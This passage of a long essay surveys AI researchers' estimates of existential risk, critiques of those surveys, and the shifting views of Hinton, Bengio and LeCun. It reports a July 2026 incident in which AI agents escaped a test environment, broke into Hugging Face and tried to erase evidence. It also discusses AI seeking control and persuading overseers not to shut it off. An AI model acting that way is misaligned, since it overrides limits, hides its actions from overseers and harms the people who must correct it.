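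AI Impacts published the answers 21 months after collecting them. It also thinks they underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it finds respondents.

### Surveys that asked a different question

Other researchers got lower or less alarming numbers, mostly because they asked different questions. The closest to a repeat was a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and received 524 replies. Grace and colleagues report that the median in that survey for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%.

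In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at conferences on language processing, the branch of AI that soon produced ChatGPT. They asked whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed, even before the public warnings of 2023. Only about 5% of the people they wanted to reach took part. The 36% can't be converted into a probability of extinction, because such a catastrophe wouldn't necessarily end humanity, and because one person may call a 1% chance plausible while another requires 30%.

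O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and received 4,260 usable responses, which they report in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let people answer in their own words rather than asking for probabilities. They sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories.

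| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in the media and in policy. They conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal technology" and worry about how people use it. But Karanam, who did most of the sorting, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future systems. The last three rows of the table total at most 8.4%, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories. No worry reached 11%, so a low figure was normal.

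This result is consistent with the AI Impacts surveys. Someone who is certain that AI already spreads misinformation and sees a 10% chance of catastrophe later this century may well name misinformation as the main worry. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had similar priorities. In the 2024 survey, 83% said that AI-made false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% and 43% said so about the two scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. The London survey is good evidence that few researchers consider extinction the main worry, but it does not show how many consider it a real possibility.

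It also suggests that researchers differ about existential risk partly because they differ about whether AGI will arrive. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were about five times as likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though only 5% of them did. Those who disagreed were five times as likely to name hype. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

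Several smaller polls of 2025 and 2026 produced more alarming results, but the organisers chose the respondents or simply took those who were willing.

- Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. One of the interviewers was David Krueger, the former Montreal student.
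- *Svenska Dagbladet*, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%. Others called the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.
- The website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years.

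A larger group gave more mixed answers about the near future. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the concentration of power with 24%, then dangerous capabilities in AI systems and the loss of a shared sense of reality, both with 22%. Because the question only covered those years, the experts had little reason to choose a danger they expected in the 2040s.

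### Thomas Dietterich and the wording of the questions

Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would be built that not every researcher expects. He wanted a careful analysis of each risk instead of a survey about how much to worry.

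He is right about the assumption in the question about five outcomes. Someone who thinks high-level machine intelligence is impossible has to imagine it anyway, so the answer doesn't show how much danger that person actually expects. But the direct extinction questions did not include the assumption, and their median answers were at least as high.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The version about loss of control did name a broad cause, and respondents gave it a higher probability. This suggests that vagueness alone did not raise the estimates, though it doesn't make them any better founded.

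In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied to many criticisms of the survey. She pointed out that half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. She also conceded that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers more than everybody dying. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she saw some evidence that literal extinction was only a small part of what they had in mind. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity" therefore overstate the survey's findings.

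More damagingly, Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI depended on how the question was asked. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who did not. People who write "5%" may only mean "very unlikely".

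Grace doubts that this effect explains the answers. A researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants a round number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and the many answers of 10%, 25% and more are even harder to explain this way. As far as she knew, nobody had replicated the effect. AI researchers also use probabilities at work, which may make them less prone to it. Until someone runs the experiment on AI researchers, though, the exact figures deserve less trust than the finding that few respondents treat the risk as zero.

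### Who answers

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. Self-selection can have a large effect. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees at a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before it began.

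Grace's team tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying respondents about $50 each. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been committed advocates. Most persuasively, respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median, 5%.

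That last check excludes the enthusiasts but doesn't account for researchers who didn't respond because they found the subject silly. An informal poll of 12 people suggested that about a tenth of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, though Grace thinks even that unlikely. Suppose 100 researchers were invited and 85 did not reply. If a tenth of the 85 would have answered 0% and the rest resembled the respondents, the share giving an "extremely bad" outcome at least 5% would drop from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%. The median would start to fall if about one in six non-respondents would have answered 0%. Two of the 12 people in Grace's poll, also one in six, had objections to such research. Neither objection implied that the risk was zero, so the median is fairly secure, though not certain.

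The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also had a low response rate. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, while Grace puts it at 4%, which counts only the 4,260 usable responses from 99,516 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents, and they acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey, as she generally does with requests from strangers. She suspected that busy senior people would do the same, leaving mostly junior researchers to answer. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell's other complaint is harder to answer, because the team did not invite people from the main conferences on AI ethics, where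 researchers study present harms. The surveys therefore describe people who build or analyse machine-learning systems, not everyone who studies AI.

Some critics also distrusted the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of the work on existential risk. Grace replied that such funding was easy to find without pleasing anyone, and that a lot of it went to paying respondents to reduce bias. The question wording and anonymised answers are public, so critics can check the work without judging her motives.

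### Whether building AI makes people good at predicting it

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that knowing how to train a neural network does not make somebody a good judge of what will happen to humanity, and their results support this. In 2023 they asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. The first group's even-chance date was 2047, and the second group's was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks, and the researchers could not explain the gap. In the 2024 survey the gap was still 56 years.

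"Superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting world events, give lower estimates of the risk than AI experts do. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked 88 of them for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median was 0.38%, against 3% for AI experts in the same study. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that could be settled within a year or two, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to events that have never happened.

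Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done any careful analysis, and Grace does not claim that they had. She defends the survey as evidence against the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That claim would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it were true, but the answers show that it was false, even if every individual number is a guess. Her defence holds for using the surveys to estimate how many researchers shared the concern, but they add very little evidence about whether the concern is correct.

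Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who examine them, or it could equally mean that people who are already worried read more about the subject. A survey that questions each person only once cannot show which explanation is right.

### The trend since 2016

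AI researchers gave extinction a noticeable probability well before 2023. Their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5% in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. It was 2% in the 2019 survey and 5% again in 2022 and 2023. Concern on this question fell slightly between the last two surveys, although the danger became front-page news in 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 10% figure from December 2024 comes from a question that asked directly about extinction. Grace's team did not ask that question in 2016, so the figure can't be compared with that year's 5%.

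Researchers changed their minds more clearly about other things.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

The median chance researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. The share of them who called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. Most of the growth in support for safety research came before ChatGPT's release, during the years when Krueger noticed colleagues politely changing the subject.

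A likely explanation is that a 5% answer meant less in 2016 than it did later. Someone who has hardly thought about the question, like Krueger's labmates in 2013, can write down 5% to be on the safe side and forget about it. The same answer means more from someone who expects the machines within twenty years and wants more research on making them safe. But Grace's team surveyed a new set of authors each time, and the field was growing quickly, so part of the change may have come from newcomers rather than researchers who changed their minds.

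## Hinton and Bengio change their minds, 2023 and after

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. For years all three played down the danger that AI might end or permanently cripple humanity. Hinton and Bengio began to warn of it in the spring of 2023, but LeCun still rejects the idea. Hinton changed his mind less than the headlines suggested, because he had already doubted in 2015 that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

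### What Hinton told Bostrom in 2015

Hinton and Nick Bostrom both spoke at a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London in 2015. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, reports that an audience member objected during Bostrom's session that people would have to work with advanced AI, or for it, and could not necessarily contain it. Bostrom said he was a little frustrated that some people thought the problem was probably hopeless and others thought it would solve itself, because both views implied that nobody had to make an effort now.

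Near the end of the meeting, Hinton told Bostrom that AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself in "the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton replied, "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people." Hinton's stated reason was that people would misuse AI, although later readers could easily take "hopeless" as a forecast of extinction.

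Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". As Khatchadourian notes, this echoes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and said that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it first and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. A baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", he said, but there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". He had no answer to the problem of control, but his forecast implied that nobody would need one for at least 55 years.

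### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton resigned from Google on 31 March 2023, according to New Statesman's *The men who made the future* (2023), and publicly explained why at the start of May. He wanted to warn people about AI without having to consider his employer. Fortune (2024) quotes his comment to the *New York Times* about the speed of progress: "Look at how it was five years ago and how it is now." He found the prospect of an equally big change over the next five years scary.

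On 3 May Hinton spoke at a conference at MIT. He said humanity's survival is threatened when "smart things can outsmart us", according to *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*, an Associated Press story carried by Courthouse News. He said an AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, but "after that, maybe not." He had no solution and was not sure there was one.

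Hinton gave his reasons more fully in a talk at Cambridge that the *New Statesman* covered. He had long believed that machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence. Neural networks learn through backpropagation, which he had helped make famous in a paper 37 years earlier, and he had assumed it could not beat a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution. "A few months ago, I suddenly changed my mind," he told the audience.

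He had come to think that digital networks have an advantage over brains, which he explained in a radio interview late that year, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. A neural network stores what it has learned in its connection weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next. Because these are only numbers, many copies of a network can learn together:

1. Engineers make identical copies of one network.
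2. Each copy looks at different data and works out how its weights should change.
3. The copies exchange these changes, and every copy applies the combined result.
4. The copies are still identical, and each has learned from data it never saw.

Suppose two copies of a neural network share a weight of 0.50. Training on one copy's data would raise it by 0.04, and training on the other's would lower it by 0.01. The average change is +0.015, so both copies set the weight to 0.515. Large networks do this for billions of weights at once.

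Hinton said that if 10,000 copies of an AI model each read a different book, all of them would learn something from all 10,000 books in the time it takes to read one. A person who read a book a week would need about 192 years to read them all.

Brains cannot share knowledge this way because no two are wired the same. A list of the connection strengths in Hinton's brain would be useless to anyone else. People have to put what they know into words, which is slow. His interviewer, Joshua Rothman, gave the example of writing a 10,000-word article that somebody else then has to read.

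By 2023, engineers had been training large networks on many machines at once for about a decade. Hinton changed his view of the method's importance after seeing what the latest systems could do. His argument explains how one network can hold far more knowledge than any person, but it does not show that the network reasons better with that knowledge. A chatbot's copies do not usually change their weights during conversations with users, so most of this sharing happens during training.

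Fast learning does not explain why a machine would try to take over, so Hinton used a second argument. To be effective, a system needs to set itself subgoals, just as someone who wants to fly to the United States first has to get to an airport. One subgoal, which Hinton summed up as "get more control", helps with almost every goal. He did not think this required an ego or a wish for power. A chess program has no inner self that longs to win, but it tries to win because its designers built it to.

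This is instrumental convergence. Hinton said other people had talked about these risks much more than he had, and called himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks". He also argued that disconnecting a dangerous system would not keep it safe, because it could persuade people to act for it. At Georgetown University in November 2025, he said a persuasive enough machine would convince the person in charge of its off switch not to use it, according to the student newspaper, The Hoya.

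| Question | Hinton's view in 2015 | Hinton's view in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When could machines match people? | Not before 2070 | They "might already be as good as us" |
| Can digital networks learn better than brains? | He did not think they could surpass brains | Yes, in that they share knowledge much faster |
| Can people control something more intelligent? | There is little precedent for it | Nobody knows how to ensure it |
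| Will people misuse AI? | Yes, governments will | Yes, as a separate danger |

Hinton had changed his mind about timing and digital learning, subjects on which he is one of the world's leading experts. He already had doubts about control and feared misuse in 2015. His change of mind is therefore better evidence that powerful AI may come soon than that it will escape control. On control, he was repeating an argument that others had already examined and disputed.

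In Cambridge, he said of his own conclusion, "I still can't take this seriously, emotionally." He also thought it was "far too late" to stop AI, because countries compete and the technology is too useful, for example in medicine. He told Rothman that someone who warns about climate change can at least tell people to burn less carbon, but that he had no such advice to give.

### Why Bengio changed his mind

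Bengio had argued for years against people who worried about existential risk from AI, including his student David Krueger. He now gives the speed of progress as a main reason for his concern. In a TED talk quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said researchers had expected AI in "decades or centuries", but "it might be just in a few years".

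In essays on his website, he has also described resisting the idea. He had heard the arguments from students and read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, but did not take them to heart. He found it hard to accept that his life's work could do great harm, and preferred to think about its benefits. After ChatGPT came out, he began to worry about the world his children and grandchild would live in.

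Bengio's account shows that a leading researcher could know the arguments for years without weighing them properly. That makes his earlier confidence less reassuring, but the arguments could still be wrong, and people can also have personal reasons for accepting a frightening idea.

Bengio worries most about agents, meaning systems that act in the world as well as answer questions. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit, to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. This resembles the "tool" that Holden Karnofsky recommended in 2012, and it faces the objection Jaan Tallinn raised in 2011, that somebody else can still build an agent. Bengio hopes that such a system could also check what agents propose to do and block dangerous actions.

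Bengio now chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the evidence on AI risks. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that it was unacceptable to deploy models that "could evade human control", and that such models were on the horizon.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Bengio's first prominent step was to sign an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Russell, Tallinn and Elon Musk also signed, but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not. The leading companies did not pause their training.

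The signatories warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so signing did not necessarily mean fearing extinction. Critics attacked the letter for opposite reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the signatories were asking for far too little. In *Time*, he called for international limits on computing power, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. The letter cited the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and neglected harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

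The second public appeal was one sentence long. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger had the idea of using a single sentence, which let people sign without agreeing on how the danger would arise or what to do about it.

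Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, but LeCun did not. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, which led some critics to dismiss it as publicity. Some signatories, including Russell, Tallinn and Shane Legg, had worried about existential risk from AI long before these companies had products to sell. Legg had called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011.

In the 2015 open letter, Russell and the other signatories mentioned only "potential pitfalls". In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of "extinction". But they gave no estimate of that risk, so someone who put it at 1% could sign in good conscience. The survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues ran that October is a better guide to the field as a whole. It found slightly less concern than in 2022.

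### Hinton's briefing of Congress

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment, broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to erase the evidence. Hinton referred to the incident repeatedly over the following months.

CNews' *«Крестный отец ИИ» призвал запретить сверхмощные нейросети* (2026), citing *The Times*, reports that on 7 September he called on governments to forbid companies to build extremely powerful AI systems. IBTimes Australia quotes him telling the BBC the same week that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next ten years. He added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", which is a good reason not to give the 10% figure much weight.

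Senator Bernie Sanders invited members of Congress from both parties to a closed briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, said that even a 1% chance of danger to humanity from a superior AI would be enough to take it seriously, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a worldwide solution.

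Afterwards, reporters asked Hinton how long Congress had to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he replied, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He said that AI had begun to design better AI and would get out of control unless people did something. He also said that many researchers now expected superintelligence in only a few years, rather than the 30 or 50 years forecast earlier.

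Hinton had answered with a deadline for making rules, but the headline of SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a South Korean report, presented his answer as a warning that people would probably lose control within a year. The two differ because a government may have to act years before a danger arrives if its measures take a long time to work.

Hinton also said, "We need to slow down." In 2023 he had thought stopping AI was unrealistic and had no advice to offer, so he had changed his mind again, this time about what people could do.

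### The paper of 28 September 2026

Hinton and Bengio next put their names to a paper on the intelligence explosion, the idea I. J. Good made famous in 1965. Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026), in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, define it as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Its more than 20 authors also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

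Another author is Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer. He chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, some of whose members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. The 2026 paper defines the term and discusses how likely such an explosion is.

The argument begins with AI companies' own reports of the work that AI already does for them. Anthropic said that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI said that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

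Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI. If a system could do their job, a company could run enough copies to equal millions of researchers. The copies would help build a better system, which would do the research even faster.

How much faster depends on how much extra researchers speed up progress. Suppose a company with 2,000 researchers gains AI workers equivalent to 2 million more, making its workforce about a thousand times larger. If progress sped up in proportion, a year's progress would take about nine hours. If every tenfold increase in the workforce only doubled the pace, progress would be eight times faster, and a year's progress would take six and a half weeks. But if a new model still took three months to train, no number of extra researchers could remove that wait.

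In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) lists obstacles that could prevent an intelligence explosion, including long training runs, limited computing power, diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Bostrom had grouped such obstacles under the name "recalcitrance". Chan and colleagues think the feedback from AI improving itself could overcome some of them, but they call the evidence preliminary and an explosion far from certain.

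They also expect great benefits if it happens, such as earlier medical cures. They describe three kinds of risk: AI may change faster than society can adapt, people may lose control of it, and whoever is ahead may gain so much power that nobody can check it. They describe human extinction only as the extreme result of losing control. An author could accept nearly the whole argument because of the other two risks, so the list of authors does not show how likely each of them thinks extinction is.

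They want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require reports on how much research AI does. They also suggest limiting how fast AI's abilities grow, building ways to shut down dangerous experiments, and preparing emergency plans. They argue that this must happen in advance, because "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins.

### LeCun and other dissenters

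LeCun took no part in the paper (HotNews, *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă*). Three days after it came out, *Fortune* published an interview with him headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In it, he called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded".

LeCun's opinion of the Hugging Face incident was very different from Hinton's. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, an Argentine report on the interview, he said that the agents had done what their designers built them to do, in an environment that OpenAI had failed to isolate properly. He blamed the people responsible for design, supervision and security, and thought better precautions could have prevented it.

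LeCun is probably right that better isolation would have stopped these agents, and their escape does not show that AI could take over the world. But since Norbert Wiener, people worried about existential risk have feared that a machine would do its assigned task in a way nobody wanted. LeCun argued in 2016 that a takeover would require designers to make many stupid mistakes at once, and the incident is at least evidence that a leading company can make serious mistakes.

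LeCun gave further reasons at a press conference in Seoul on 12 October (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that existing systems were not intelligent enough to control humanity. He thought that, outside mathematics and programming, they mostly reproduced knowledge people had already gathered. He also thought they did not understand the physical world well enough to predict what would happen next, and that doing so would require an entirely new kind of AI.

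He also expected AI to improve gradually and in many areas, so he rejected the idea that a machine with superhuman powers would suddenly appear and rule over people. He said that language models could be tuned not to give dangerous answers and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jet aircraft. He therefore opposed the calls to slow down.

LeCun and Hinton both want safety standards. LeCun compares making AI safe to making jets safe, an engineering task that people know how to do, while Hinton thinks nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent machine safe. Tuning a language model to refuse dangerous questions does not settle this, because the agents in July caused trouble by what they did rather than what they told anyone. Gradual progress would help LeCun's case more, since engineers would have time to find and correct faults in weaker systems first.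 The September paper contradicts him most clearly on whether progress will be gradual.

LeCun thinks the greater danger is that large companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors. He has a stake in this question, since he left Meta and founded a new company, AMI Labs. Both this danger and the risk of extinction could be real, because companies can exploit justified rules as well as unjustified ones.

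Not all dissenters share LeCun's reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will transform society over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. They think the danger depends on how much power people give a system, and that intelligence alone does not bring power. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI, because they fear restrictions would concentrate power. Their point about slow adoption is strong for offices and hospitals, but it applies less to AI research inside a company that has already handed much of that work to its own systems.

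### Hinton's position in the autumn of 2026

Hinton now suggests that people might survive alongside more intelligent machines if developers make AIs "so they really care about us". He said in an October interview that humanity would otherwise be "toast" (IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026)). At a festival in Tenerife that month, he compared such an AI to a mother caring for her child. In 2015, a baby's control over its mother had been his one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and he had explained it by biology. AIs lack that biology, and nobody has shown how to give them a dependable substitute.

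He does not regard himself as a "doomer". In an early November interview with *The Guardian*, summarised in TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, he said, "My gut is that we're still in control." He thought people might well be able to do something if they made a big effort, though he also said that humanity might have been better off without AI. He wants companies to prove to an independent authority that a model does more good than harm before they release it, as drug companies must in the United States.

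444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that Hinton thought it might take a disaster to make world leaders take the danger seriously, and that one could come that year or the next. His examples were a worldwide power cut and an attack that shuts down the global payment system for a week. People would recover from either, so he was not predicting extinction within fourteen months.

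A week later, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, held from 9 to 11 November, Paul Christiano sounded more alarmed. Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, compared the chance of an AI takeover within three years to a coin toss if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years at 15%. The two estimates can be consistent, because the coin toss assumes that nobody intervenes.

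Hinton said he found it terrifying that Christiano thought a takeover could happen within 18 months, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Hinton himself had spoken of AI surpassing human intelligence within ten years. His alarm was partly a reaction to Christiano's forecast, which is itself a subjective estimate.

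Hinton's own published estimates have also become more worrying, though they are hard to compare. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. In September 2026 he accepted a figure of 10% within a decade. If the risk stayed the same in each of three decades, the 30-year total would be about 27%. But he may expect most of the danger in the first decade, in which case the total could be much the same as before.

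On 13 November Hinton joined the European Union's heads of government in Dublin for part of an informal meeting, as NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) reports. He had said beforehand that he would pass Christiano's warning on to government leaders that day and see how they reacted. The EU's leaders treated AI as a strategic subject of its own for the first time, and also discussed jobs, democracy and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. They plan to discuss AI again in February 2027.

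## Did AI companies invent the concern?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and some critics have treated the whole concern as company publicity ever since. People often conflate three claims. The first is that company leaders invented the idea that AI could kill everyone. The second is that the companies promote an older idea because it makes their products look powerful or encourages rules that suit them. The third is that the fear came first and helped to create the companies. The first and third claims contradict each other, because OpenAI can't have invented a fear that led to its founding.

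### The idea is older than the companies

Critics rarely claim in writing that AI companies invented the concern. Andrew Ng came close in October 2023, when he said that some large companies did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and use, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) also quotes Geoffrey Hinton's reply that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit a "conspiracy theory". "Creating fear" can mean inventing a danger or spreading alarm about one that others described. Ng presumably meant spreading alarm, because he had publicly dismissed the danger in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed.

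Katja Grace says people have often "condescendingly informed" her of the stronger version of this claim. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, she responds with a year-by-year account, starting in 2008, of her life among people worried about AI risk. Statements by the AI companies' founders also help to date the concern.

| Founder | Earlier statement or discussion | Company |
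|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2008: even a small probability of superintelligence calls for serious thought | DeepMind, 2010 |
| Elon Musk | 2014: AI is "our biggest existential threat" | OpenAI, 2015 |
| Sam Altman | February 2015: superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | OpenAI, 2015 |
| Dario Amodei | 2011 and 2013: debates the risk with people who fear it | Anthropic, 2021 |

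Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good described the danger decades before any of the AI companies existed, so the companies did not invent the concern. But Scott Alexander overstates the case in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) when he writes that the companies' leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. In a 2011 conversation, Amodei was the sceptic and suggested that there might be no danger to avert.

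A commenter on Grace's post asked whether anyone had "invented" the idea to sell products and answered, "Obviously not." The commenter was less sure whether anyone was using it for that purpose, writing, "I can't immediately say no!"

### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applies it to AI companies in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that if a machine could kill everyone, it must also be important enough to deserve a huge share of society's money. He doesn't doubt that the employees who give such warnings believe them.

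Seymour also thinks the warnings rest on a confusion about goals. He writes that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so a "goal" is only an observer's name for regular behaviour and cannot cause new goals such as self-preservation. This objection is to the argument itself and would matter even if no company made money from AI. But people worried about loss of control can accept much of it, because they fear what a system does, whether or not it has wishes.

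Someone can argue that fear sells AI without accusing anyone of lying. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, and jokes that an AI that could wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". He calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", so no evidence about a speaker's motives could count against his claim, which makes it hard to test.

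Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. They emphasise efficiency and empowerment, and his examples show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. So in paid advertising, companies mostly present AI as helpful and harmless. If fear sells AI, it probably works better on investors and journalists than on ordinary customers.

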